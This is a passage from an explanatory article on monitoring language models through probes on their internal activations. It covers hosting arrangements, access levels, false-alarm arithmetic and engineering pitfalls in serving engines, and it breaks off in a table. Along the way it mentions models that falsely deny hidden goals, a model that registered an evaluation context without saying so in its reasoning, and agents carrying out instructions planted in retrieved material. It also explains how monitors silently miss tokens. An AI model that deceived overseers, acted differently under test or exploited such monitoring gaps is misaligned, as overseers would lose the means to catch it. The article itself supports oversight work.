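# Monitoring a language model's internal activations when someone else serves the model

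## What it means to monitor a model's internal activations

Activation monitoring means watching a language model for misuse or misbehaviour by reading its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The model generates text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it computes many thousands of activations that users don't see. A small classifier can take these as input while the model runs and raise an alarm when they resemble activations from known cases of, for example, a lie or a request for help with a cyberattack.

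AI companies already monitor activations on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind built to catch cyberattack requests, and its findings fed into a system that now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI described a layered system on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, classifiers on the model's internal activity do the first screening, and an AI reviewer then reads the conversation, reasoning and tool use.

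Both companies run the models they train, so their monitors have direct access to the activations. Most organisations that use a language model send text to someone else's computers and get text back. Whether they can monitor activations depends on what the owner of those computers is willing to do.

### One token's path through the model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of similar layers. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each one, its embedding. A vector here is just a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. With h₀ for the embedding and F₁, F₂ and so on for the computation in each layer, the vector develops like this:

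h₁ = h₀ + F₁(h₀)

h₂ = h₁ + F₂(h₁)

and so on to the top of the stack. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, break each update into two additions. An attention module first adds information from other positions in the text. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position on its own and adds its result too. Attention is the reason these vectors are worth monitoring. The token "dose" starts from the same embedding whether the preceding sentences concern a child's fever or a plan to poison someone, and attention brings that difference into the vector.

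The vector for one token after one layer is a **hidden state**. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the hidden state after layer 31 is the embedding plus the outputs of the first 31 layers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 hidden states. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats.

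In attention, each layer rescales a token's hidden state and multiplies it by three fixed matrices to get three vectors, the query, the key and the value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as the information a token is looking for, the key as what a token offers and the value as the content it contributes. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes their values according to how well each key matches the query. Old keys and values never change, and recomputing them for every new token would be slow, so the software keeps them in memory in the **key-value cache**. One parallel pass over the prompt fills the cache, and each generated token then adds another key and value at each layer.

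This cache holds keys and values rather than the hidden states a monitor needs. The model computes the keys and values from the hidden states, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) shows that they contain no information the hidden states lack. The software doesn't need the hidden states after a token has passed through the model's layers, so a monitor must capture them as the model produces them, or somebody must compute them again.

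### From a hidden state to an alarm

The simplest classifier for hidden states is the **linear probe**:

score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The operation w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bias b is a number that shifts this sum up or down, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

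Take a toy model whose hidden states have three entries, and a probe with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For one token the model computes h = (1.2, −0.6, 0.4). Then

w · h = (2 × 1.2) + (−1 × −0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.2

Adding b gives 2.2, and sigmoid(2.2) is about 0.90. If the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.8, this token sets off the alarm. The next token has h = (0.3, 0.8, −0.4), so w · h = 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.4. Adding b gives −1.4, and the score is about 0.20, which is too low to set off the alarm.

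Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a hidden state extends along it. The probe works to the extent that the model represents the property as a direction. Barez and colleagues call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis and regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has well-documented exceptions.

A conversation has many tokens and the operator usually wants one verdict on it, so the monitor needs a rule for combining scores. The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline averages w · h over all tokens, then adds the bias and applies the sigmoid. For the two toy tokens, the average is 1.4, adding the bias gives 0.4, and the final score is about 0.60, below the threshold. A rule that takes the highest single score gives 0.90 and raises the alarm on the same text. The probe's weights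 are learned from labelled examples. Real probes read one chosen layer or several. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared candidate layers and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

An **activation monitor** consists of one or more such probes, their thresholds, and a predefined response to an alarm. It can stop the model's answer, alert a person, or pass the conversation to a more expensive reviewer.

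### Why read hidden states when the text is available

The established alternative is a monitor that reads text, often a language model itself. It receives the user's prompt, the model's answer, the commands the model sends to outside tools and sometimes the model's written reasoning. It can run anywhere this transcript can be sent. A monitor that reads hidden states can't, so it needs another advantage to justify using it.

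The simpler argument for probes is that they need much less computation than a second language model. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitoring model about as capable as the first could double the cost of each interaction, whereas a probe reuses hidden states that the first model has to compute anyway. A linear probe on a vector of 8,000 numbers needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, a million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues report computational savings of six orders of magnitude over medium-sized language-model monitors of similar accuracy. These savings depend on their assumption that the monitored model is already running and its hidden states are accessible. Anyone who has to run the model a second time to obtain them must repeat the whole computation.

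The other argument is that hidden states may reveal what the text leaves out. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports an example from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6. In a staged scenario, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test, but Anthropic's tool for translating hidden states into English produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context" for the same episode. The tool is itself a trained model, so its phrases are evidence that still needs checking rather than a direct reading of the hidden states.

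Researchers dispute how far this second argument goes. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, observes that a given model computes its hidden states from the input by a fixed calculation, so anyone with the complete input and unlimited means of analysing it could in principle find whatever a probe finds. A probe that beats a text monitor therefore shows that the information is easier to extract from hidden states, not that the text lacked it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, offer a case on the other side. They took two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts matched in structure. Their probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The two findings are compatible because Gao's argument concerns a single fixed model, while these two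 models differed in their training, which the transcript does not record. Hollinsworth and colleagues also describe the results of earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed.

### The four parties

Four roles matter here. The **developer** trains the model. The **host** runs it on its own hardware. The **deployer** builds a product on the hosted model. A **third party** writes or operates a monitor but neither trained nor hosts the model. One organisation can fill several roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and sells access to it, but different organisations often fill them. For instance, Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3 and released it as an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its parameters and run it. Baseten, which runs models for paying customers, hosts Kimi K3 and offers it through a shared interface and on dedicated deployments.

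For example, a hospital might rent an open-weight model from a host of this kind to draft replies to patients' messages. It might also hire an outside firm whose probe flags conversations in which a wrong answer could seriously harm someone, so that a nurse can look at them first. The hospital is the deployer and the firm is the third party. The developer published the weights and may not know about the hospital.

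A patient writes to ask whether she can take a second tablet. The hospital's software sends her message to the host, which computes the hidden states and the reply, then sends the reply back. The outside firm can build a probe by downloading the same weights and collecting hidden states from its own copy, but it doesn't have the hidden states for this patient's message. To use the probe on real traffic, the firm must persuade the host to install it or to send the hidden states out. Otherwise, it must obtain the transcript and run the message through its own copy of the model, which takes more computation and puts a patient's words on another company's machines.

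Who can train and install the probe depends on which model the hospital chooses and who runs it. If the hospital had bought servers and run the model itself, it would be the host and could install the probe without asking anyone. The firm could not have trained the probe if the hospital had chosen a closed model, because the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and the firm would have had no copy to work with.

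### Measuring hits and false alarms

The hospital needs to know how well the probe works, whoever runs it. **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the monitor's threshold raises both, so evaluators often fix the false-positive rate and report the recall at that rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and their best language-model monitor caught 55%.

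Suppose the hospital's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, 20 of which could lead to serious harm, and the probe performs as it did in that test. It flags about 9 of the 20 and misses 11. It also flags 1% of the 9,980 harmless conversations, or about 100. The nurses get about 109 alarms a day, and about one in twelve is real. McKenzie and colleagues tested on equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, where nearly every alarm would be real at the same two rates. They concluded that neither their probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects the user, though a probe could serve as a first filter before a check that uses more compute.

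A third measure, **AUROC**, does without a threshold. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of recall against false-positive rate as the threshold moves through all its values. The area equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

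where S⁺ is the score of the harmful case and S⁻ that of the harmless one. Say two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. They form six pairs, and the harmful case wins in five of them, every pair except 0.6 against 0.7. The AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An operator who can tolerate no false alarms would still have to set the threshold at 0.7 or higher, and would then catch only half of the harmful cases. A few harmless cases with high scores barely lower the AUROC, but they can make the monitor useless at the threshold its operator needs. Gao found an extreme example on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an AI agent retrieves with its tools. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught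 none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once in ten attempts. Gao considers the test too small to be conclusive, having required at least 40 such cases in advance.

False-positive rates also need a unit, because a probe can score every token, every message or every conversation. Even if the rate per message is low, the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a long conversation. Gao calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless items and its errors are independent, a harmless task with ten items has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm, and a task with twenty items has a 64% chance.

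## Who hosts the model and what access that leaves

A hospital that wants to monitor its model's activations has to decide first who will host the model, because even a probe with excellent test results is useless if the host returns only text.

### Six levels of access

Every deployer has at least the prompts its software sends, the answers it receives and the tool calls it carries out. This text is enough for keyword filters, human review or a second language model that reads the transcript, but not for a probe, which reads the model's activations. Hosts differ in how much of the model's written reasoning they include with the text.

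Some hosts add token probabilities, usually as natural logarithms called logprobs. Suppose the hospital's assistant writes "take 500 mg", and the model had assigned "500" a probability of 0.41 and "250" a probability of 0.38. The sentence looks confident, but the dose was close to a coin toss. A monitor could send a nurse every answer that contains a number with a probability below, say, 0.6. It would miss a harmful answer to which the model assigns a high probability. Token probabilities also reveal very little about the hidden states. For two tokens i and j,

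log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (uᵢ − uⱼ) · h

where h is the final hidden state after the model's last rescaling, and uᵢ is the row for token i in the matrix that converts hidden states into vocabulary scores. For the two doses the left side is about 0.08, which gives one equation for several thousand unknowns. A host that returns the 20 likeliest tokens supplies 19 such equations, all about the last layer.

A host can also keep the hidden states private, run a probe on them and return the scores. The customer can then set its own threshold and pass suspicious conversations to a more expensive reviewer. If the host returns one score per token, the customer can also choose how to combine them. It can undo the sigmoid on each score s to recover the probe's raw output, w · h + b = ln(s / (1 − s)), and then take the average or the maximum. Scores of 0.90 and 0.20, for example, convert back to 2.2 and −1.4.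 If the host returns only one score per conversation, the customer has to accept the host's rule for combining them. In either case, the customer can't use the scores to train a probe for a new kind of harm. It also can't tell from a run of low scores whether the traffic is harmless or the host has attached the probe to the wrong layer.

If the host sends out hidden states from chosen layers, an outside firm can train as many probes on them as it likes and replace any probe without asking the host. However, it can only probe the layers the host chose, and the data are large. For one token at one layer, a hidden state with 8,000 entries at two bytes each takes 16 kilobytes, while the token's text takes a few bytes. A conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 16 megabytes for a single layer and about 1.3 gigabytes for all 80 layers of a model like Llama-3.3-70B.

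With activations from every layer, the firm can find where a given harm shows most clearly and build probes that combine several layers. It can't change a hidden state and watch what happens to the answer, so it can't test whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. The developer of a closed model has a reason to refuse this much access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that some internal data, such as the products of weights and activations, may allow an outsider to reconstruct the model's parameters. In the simplest case, a matrix W turns an input x with d entries into y = Wx, and d linearly independent inputs and their outputs determine W.

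Anyone who has the weights can run the model, collect hidden states for any text, change them during the computation and train the model further. But the weights contain no record of the hospital's traffic. A monitoring plan therefore has to provide access to the model for training the probe and access to each live request for running the probe.

### Who controls the computation

If a hospital runs a model on its own servers, its engineers choose the serving engine, the software that batches requests and runs the model. They can add code that copies hidden states as the model produces them, but they have to build and maintain it themselves. Renting machines from a cloud company changes little as long as the hospital's engineers still run the engine. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying the insides of models, made its own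 version of the SGLang engine to collect activations from very large models. Goodfire found that the optimisations that make such engines fast also make activations harder to collect.

A customer who uses an inference provider does not have to run the model, but gives up control over how it is run. In a dedicated deployment, the provider reserves machines for one customer, so it can add a monitor there without affecting anyone else's traffic. The contract determines whether it will. Monitoring is harder on a shared API because the provider processes many customers' requests together. A probe for one customer, such as a hospital, would have to pick out that customer's tokens.

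A customer who buys a closed model from its developer depends on whatever monitoring the developer chooses to share. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, as it stood on 4 September 2026, describes one such arrangement, in which OpenAI reviews the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misread its instructions, for instance before it deletes data or transfers sensitive records. The review runs asynchronously, so an action may be complete before OpenAI raises a concern.

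The customer can register a server to receive alerts. Each alert contains only an identification number, which the customer uses to look up a category of concern. The category can be missing, for instance if the customer's contract forbids OpenAI to retain its data. This gives the customer less access than the probe-score level, because it gets no score and has no threshold to set. OpenAI can also stop a conversation, and the customer's software then receives an error and can't resume the conversation. This works only if the requests preserve the conversation's context in one of three ways that OpenAI supports. On other requests through its Responses API, OpenAI can send alerts but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. Requests through its Chat Completions API get none of this monitoring, although other safety checks still apply. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended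 as a precaution*, an organisation can also receive these alerts for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but must set up the ChatGPT alerts separately.

When a cloud platform resells a closed model, it adds another company between the developer and the customer. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) states that Amazon's own inference engine serves the model, and that customers can use AWS controls to govern access and audit their calls. HKU SPACE's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS article from September 2026, adds that automated safeguards inside the Bedrock service watch for misuse in real time and can pause or stop activity. Protections built into the chips keep AWS's staff from reading prompts and answers during inference, so a customer who wants to know about alerts should ask which company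 receives them.

| Arrangement | Who controls the computation | Who can install a probe | Who sees alerts | Who can block a response at the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Rented machines, own serving engine | Deployer, on a cloud company's machines | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Dedicated deployment at an inference provider | Provider, on machines reserved for the deployer | Provider, or the deployer if the contract allows it to add code | Whoever the contract names | Provider, on terms agreed with the deployer |
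| Shared open-weight API | Provider | Provider | Provider, unless it forwards them | Provider |
| Closed model from its developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, and the customer where the developer offers alerts | Developer |
| Closed model resold by a cloud platform | Cloud company, running the developer's model | Cloud company and developer, by agreement | Depends on their agreement | Safeguards inside the cloud service |

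The last column omits two things a deployer can do in every arrangement. The hospital's software can hold back an answer it has received, and it can refuse to carry out a tool call. It can't intercept calls to tools that the host runs itself. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, lists such built-in tools, including web search and file search, alongside the customer's own functions.

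### What commercial interfaces return

The same reference page, as of 10 September 2026, lists the extra outputs a customer may request from OpenAI. They include search results, images, logprobs and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, but not hidden states. The encrypted copy lets a customer carry the reasoning into the next request without OpenAI storing it, but a text monitor can't read the copy.

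OpenAI's strongest models don't return token log probabilities (logprobs). As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from any request whose reasoning effort isn't set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they never return logprobs. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, as does GPT-6 Sol, but they return logprobs only when reasoning is turned off.

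An interface may accept a request for token probabilities and still fail to return them. In spring 2026, developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* compared several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token, but the server failed when a tester asked for two or more alternatives. One participant later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These results come from users' tests, not from OpenAI, and the behaviour changed while the thread was active. A monitor that depends on these probabilities therefore needs regular tests to confirm that the interface still returns them.

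Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, as of 24 November 2026, the layer ignores requests for logprobs and always returns the field empty, without an error. An uncertainty monitor moved from OpenAI's models to Claude would therefore keep running with no data. The layer also leaves out Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic's native interface gives a text monitor more to read because it can return a summary of that reasoning, though not the full text.

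Google's newer Gemini models give less access to logprobs than earlier ones did. In June 2025, Google Cloud listed average logprobs, detailed logprobs and safety ratings among the fields of a Gemini response, and a month later Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* presented logprobs as a way to see into the model's choices. Newer models then stopped returning them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum that was online by 26 August 2026, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one fits the tests J_Kvt ran on two of Google's interfaces. Another user reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions interface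 has no setting for logprobs.

According to the September 2026 announcements, customers who use GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock will get access controls and records of their calls, but neither lets them see the model's internal computation. OpenAI's limit on logprobs for Astra probably applies on Bedrock too, which a customer can check with a test request.

Open-weight providers could offer more access, since they have no secret weights to protect. Baseten's announcement of Kimi K3 describes an interface compatible with OpenAI's but mentions neither logprobs nor hidden states. Compatibility guarantees only the format, as Anthropic's empty field shows, so customers have to test what this interface returns too. Goodfire's Ember offered much more, giving outsiders a view of a model's internals. Goodfire announced it as the first hosted interface for interpretability, the study of how models work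 inside. Ember ran open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and interpreted them with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, that people can label more easily.

### Why an audit needs different access from a monitor

Most published work on access to AI models concerns audits, in which outsiders examine a system for a limited time. Casper and colleagues describe levels of access using terms borrowed from software testing. With **black-box** access, an auditor can only send inputs and study outputs. **Grey-box** access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations. **White-box** access is complete, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. Casper and colleagues also define **de facto white-box** access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model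 but not copy its parameters. Separately, **outside-the-box** access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

They argue that black-box audits are too weak because an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and can't study a model's parts separately. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by tailoring its answers to their politics. Black-box tests can find cases of this but can't rule it out. An auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't do it if no classifier could tell from the model's hidden states whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. In practice, an auditor can try only some classifiers, so failing to find the information is weaker evidence than the example suggests.

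By these definitions, an activation monitor needs only grey-box access. But Casper and colleagues' list of the techniques each level allows puts interpretability beyond grey-box access, because its example of grey-box access is token probabilities. A contract for "grey-box access" may therefore not cover hidden states. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the same levels but distinguishes darker from lighter grey. It counts methods that read individual layers as grey-box, including probes that detect when a model is making things up.

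*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues only that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results reflect how the system behaves and the method works on any kind of model. It also warns that stronger access brings risks, and it leaves open when an audit needs that access. Text monitors also work on any model, so the hospital can keep one in place when it changes models, whereas a probe works only on the model whose hidden states it was built for.

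A monitor needs access to every request because it has to check other people's inputs as they arrive, whereas an auditor can choose the inputs and repeat a test later. In the hospital with 20 dangerous conversations a day, the probe catches 9 of them. If the host passed on hidden states for only one conversation in a hundred, the same probe would catch about one every eleven days. That sample might be enough for an audit that estimates how often such conversations occur, but it would leave nearly all of the patients concerned unchecked.

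A monitor meant to prevent harm also has to finish before the answer reaches the patient or the tool call runs, whereas an auditor can wait hours for a result. This favours the host, which has the hidden states as soon as the model produces them.

A monitor also needs someone with the authority to act on an alarm. Unlike an auditor, who writes a report, a monitor's operator may have to cut off a paying customer within seconds, and will sometimes do so wrongly. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their systems. An outside firm that can raise alarms but can't block the model's answers needs an agreement with whoever can block them, and that agreement should set how quickly they will respond.

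The arrangements that Casper and colleagues propose for secure audits only partly suit monitoring by a third party. They suggest that auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. A firm could train a probe on a closed model this way, but it couldn't monitor live traffic afterwards. The flexible query interface is a better fit. The auditor writes tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer runs them on the real one. A third party could deliver a monitor this way, but it would have to hand over the training code instead of a finished probe, because the mock model's hidden states won't match the real model's.

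### Choosing a monitor for a hosting arrangement

A deployer can work through these questions in order and stop at the first arrangement that fits.

1. Do you run the serving engine yourself, on your own or rented machines? Then you can install an activation monitor on any layer and let it block answers.
2. Does a provider run an open-weight model for you? Ask it to install the probe, and agree in writing which requests it will cover, who gets the alerts and who may block. A dedicated deployment makes this easier than a shared API.
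3. Has the provider refused, although the weights are public? Record the transcripts and replay them through your own copy of the model. You can prevent harm this way only if you hold back each answer until the replay has finished.
4. Is the model closed? Check that the developer's monitoring covers the model and the interface you use, and sign up for its alerts. Add a text monitor of your own. If you want probes as well, you'll have to run them on a surrogate, a different model that reads the same transcript.
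5. Does the model take actions that nobody can undo? Whichever monitor you have, require a person's approval in your own software before such an action runs. OpenAI recommends this even to customers whose conversations it monitors.

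## Reading hidden states from a running model server

A hospital that runs its own model, or a host that has agreed to install a probe, still has to get the hidden states out of the serving engine. Doing this on live traffic means working around many of the techniques that make engines such as vLLM and SGLang fast.

### How a server processes a request

Suppose a patient's message and the hospital's standing instructions total 600 tokens. The engine first runs all 600 through the model in parallel. This phase, called **prefill**, also produces the first token of the reply. The engine then generates the rest one token at a time, a phase called **decode**, so a reply of 200 tokens takes one prefill pass and 199 decode passes.

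One conversation in decode would leave most of a GPU (the chip that does the model's arithmetic) idle, so engines use **continuous batching**. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes how the engine builds a new batch for every pass, mixing prefill and decode tokens from different requests and stacking them in one table. If three other conversations are in decode when the patient's message arrives, each layer handles a table of 603 rows in the first pass and four rows in the next.

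A **hook** is a function that the software runs at a chosen point in the model. PyTorch, the programming library developers use to write most of these models, can call a hook whenever a layer finishes and pass it the layer's output. A hook on layer 31 would receive all 603 rows. It could copy them elsewhere, or immediately multiply each row by the probe's weights and keep only the 603 scores.

A correct monitor collects one hidden state per probed layer for every token the model processes, in the right order and assigned to the right conversation. In this example, the model processes 799 tokens, because the engine never feeds the reply's last token back into it. The simplest test of an installation is to compare this number with the number of hidden states the hook delivers for each layer. This test catches several, but not all, of the problems below.

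### Matching rows to conversations

The table's rows aren't labeled by request, so the monitor has to get the labels from the engine's records. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from a UK government code repository, reads the lists of request numbers and starting positions, then splits the table by request. Many engines also split long prompts into chunks and process one chunk per pass. Without the position of each chunk, the monitor would treat one long message as several short ones.

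Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, measured what happens when the matching fails. Their system, LMSM, runs probes inside vLLM and withholds each reply until the required checks finish. It normally stores each probe's running results under the request's number. For the experiment, they stored the results under the row number instead and did not clear them when a new request took over a row. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions under one probe policy. In 878 cases, the server released a reply to a harmful prompt that the correct version had refused, and nothing in that policy detected the fault.

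A user of SGLang reported a similar fault in ordinary use. When the user sent several prompts in a batch, SGLang attached their hidden states to only one or a few of the outputs, though a batch of one worked. A tester should therefore send different prompts at the same time and compare each prompt's score with the score it gets when sent alone.

Small differences in this test are normal because the other requests in a batch slightly affect how a GPU rounds its results. When Zhang and colleagues submitted every prompt twice, the two copies received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs, even though each decision used data from the right request. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which removes this effect but slows the server, all 5,964 pairs agreed.

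### Models split across GPUs

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. Under **tensor parallelism**, one way to split a model across GPUs, each GPU computes part of every layer and the GPUs then add their parts together. A hook that runs before this addition can receive a vector with the right length but the wrong values. The probe still returns a score and the number of hidden states is correct, so finding the error requires comparing the hidden states with those from a known correct run.

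After the addition every GPU holds the same complete vector, so a hook on all eight GPUs would deliver eight copies. *vLLM-Lens* captures the vector on only one GPU. **Pipeline parallelism** divides the model by layer instead, so a hook for layer 31 has to be on the GPU that runs that layer. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, which handles both cases with a separate collector on each GPU. DMI-Lib labels every record with the GPU's position in the parallel setup so that another program can assemble the pieces later.

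### Recorded graphs that skip hooks

A GPU runs many short programs called kernels, which the main processor normally launches one by one. During decode, these launches take up a noticeable share of the time. Engines avoid this by recording the whole sequence as a **CUDA graph** and replaying it with a single command. According to *Breaking the Ice* (2026), vLLM records the graph at startup by running a dummy pass through the model.

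An ordinary hook is Python code on the main processor. It runs during recording but not during replay, so the monitor receives some hidden states at startup and then none. The failure can also be partial. *CoRun* (2026) notes that engines commonly use graphs for decode and launch kernels individually for prefill. On such a server, a hook would still deliver hidden states for patients' questions but miss nearly all of those for the assistant's answers.

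The operator can switch graphs off and use a Python hook, but Zhang and colleagues' server kept only 35% to 49% of its normal throughput this way on a model with 4 billion parameters. It is better to make the copying step a GPU kernel and record it in the graph with the other kernels. LMSM's kernel copies the rows into a fixed block of memory and writes the number of the current step beside them. If that number isn't the expected one, the hidden states are left over from an earlier pass, and the user gets a standard refusal. When the researchers disabled the copying after startup, the server refused all 384 test requests.

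Graphs also add rows to the hidden states, because each graph has a fixed size and the engine pads smaller batches with dummy tokens. In *CoRun*'s example, a pass with 31 tokens uses a graph for 32, so a monitor has to drop the extra row.

### Cached prefixes

Suppose 400 of the patient's 600 tokens are the hospital's instructions, which are the same in every request. An engine with **prefix caching** reuses the keys and values for those 400 tokens from an earlier request and doesn't process the tokens again. The hook then receives 200 rows instead of 600. By the second message of a conversation, the engine may skip the entire first exchange.

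The sign of this problem is that a request returns all of the prompt's hidden states the first time but fewer when repeated. In the discussion of a proposed repair, SGLang's *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), a user reported that even with the repair, sending the same query several times reduced the prompt's hidden states to a single row.

Missing rows can change the result of any probe that averages over tokens. Suppose the raw scores, w · h, add up to −320 over the 400 instruction tokens and to 100 over the 200 new ones. The average over all 600 is −0.37, and with a bias of zero the sigmoid gives 0.41. If the hook receives only the new tokens, the average is 0.5 and the final score is 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the same message would raise an alarm only if the server had already cached the instruction tokens.

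Switching the cache off would solve this, but few hosts will agree. The provider Baseten says in *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* that the share of prompts it can serve from the cache affects throughput more than any other factor. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a score from the first computation remains valid, apart from rounding. A monitor can therefore store the sum of the scores and the number of tokens with each cached prefix, and add to them when the prefix is reused. It has to discard these sums when the probe changes. LMSM uses a simpler method, reading the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes. This suits a probe trained on that position.

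### Draft tokens that the model rejects

**Speculative decoding** leaves the monitor with too many hidden states, rather than too few as prefix caching does. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The engine discards the first wrong guess and all the guesses after it, but the large model has already computed hidden states for them.

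Most of these hidden states can belong to text that nobody receives. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* reports that in chat traffic, a typical step rejects five of the eight positions it checks. If the monitor takes the highest score in a conversation, one rejected token can raise an alarm about words the patient never saw. The monitor therefore has to wait until the engine accepts or rejects each guessed token before counting its score. LMSM doesn't support speculative decoding and won't start when it is on.

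### Quantised weights

Hosts often **quantise** a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Kimi K3's published weights already use a 4-bit format, and Baseten often converts other models to one. Rounding the weights slightly changes the hidden states, but checking counts won't reveal this. Whoever trains the probe should collect hidden states from the version the host serves, and test the probe's accuracy again if the format later changes. Serving software can also affect hidden states. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, warns of bugs from small mismatches between vLLM's hidden states and those from Transformers, the library researchers commonly use instead.

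### What the engines and their plug-ins offer

vLLM has had a built-in way to save hidden states since version 0.18.0. Its developers added it mainly for people who train draft models, many of which take the large model's hidden states as input. Schmitt-Ulms explains that the feature sets up a dummy draft model that does no drafting. It simply stores the hidden states it receives in its own section of the cache, and a second component, a connector, writes them to disk.

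According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the operator names the layers when starting the server. Each request then produces a file of token IDs and their hidden states, and the response includes the file's path. By default the file covers only the prompt. A field in the request adds the reply, so the host should set that field itself rather than rely on each customer's software. The operator must also turn off chunked prefill. Because extraction uses the setting that normally selects a draft model, a host would probably have to give up speculative decoding too. The project page for IBM's *vLLM Hook*, a competing plug-in, says the built-in feature leaves less memory for the key-value cache.

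SGLang has a launch option that makes the server return hidden states with its answers. The two faults described above, in batches and with cached prefixes, occurred in these hidden states, so an operator should run both tests on the installed version before relying on it. Yu and colleagues used a debugging feature in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM that outputs intermediate results. At one request per second, a 4-billion-parameter model took 9.3 milliseconds per token with this feature on, compared with 4.5 milliseconds in vLLM without capture. Part of that gap may come from differences between the engines.

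Several plug-ins do better than these built-in routes, at least in their own developers' tests:

| Method | What it does | Reported cost | Model size in test | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSM in vLLM | Scores hidden states on the GPU | At most 3.6% of throughput | 4 billion | Zhang and colleagues |
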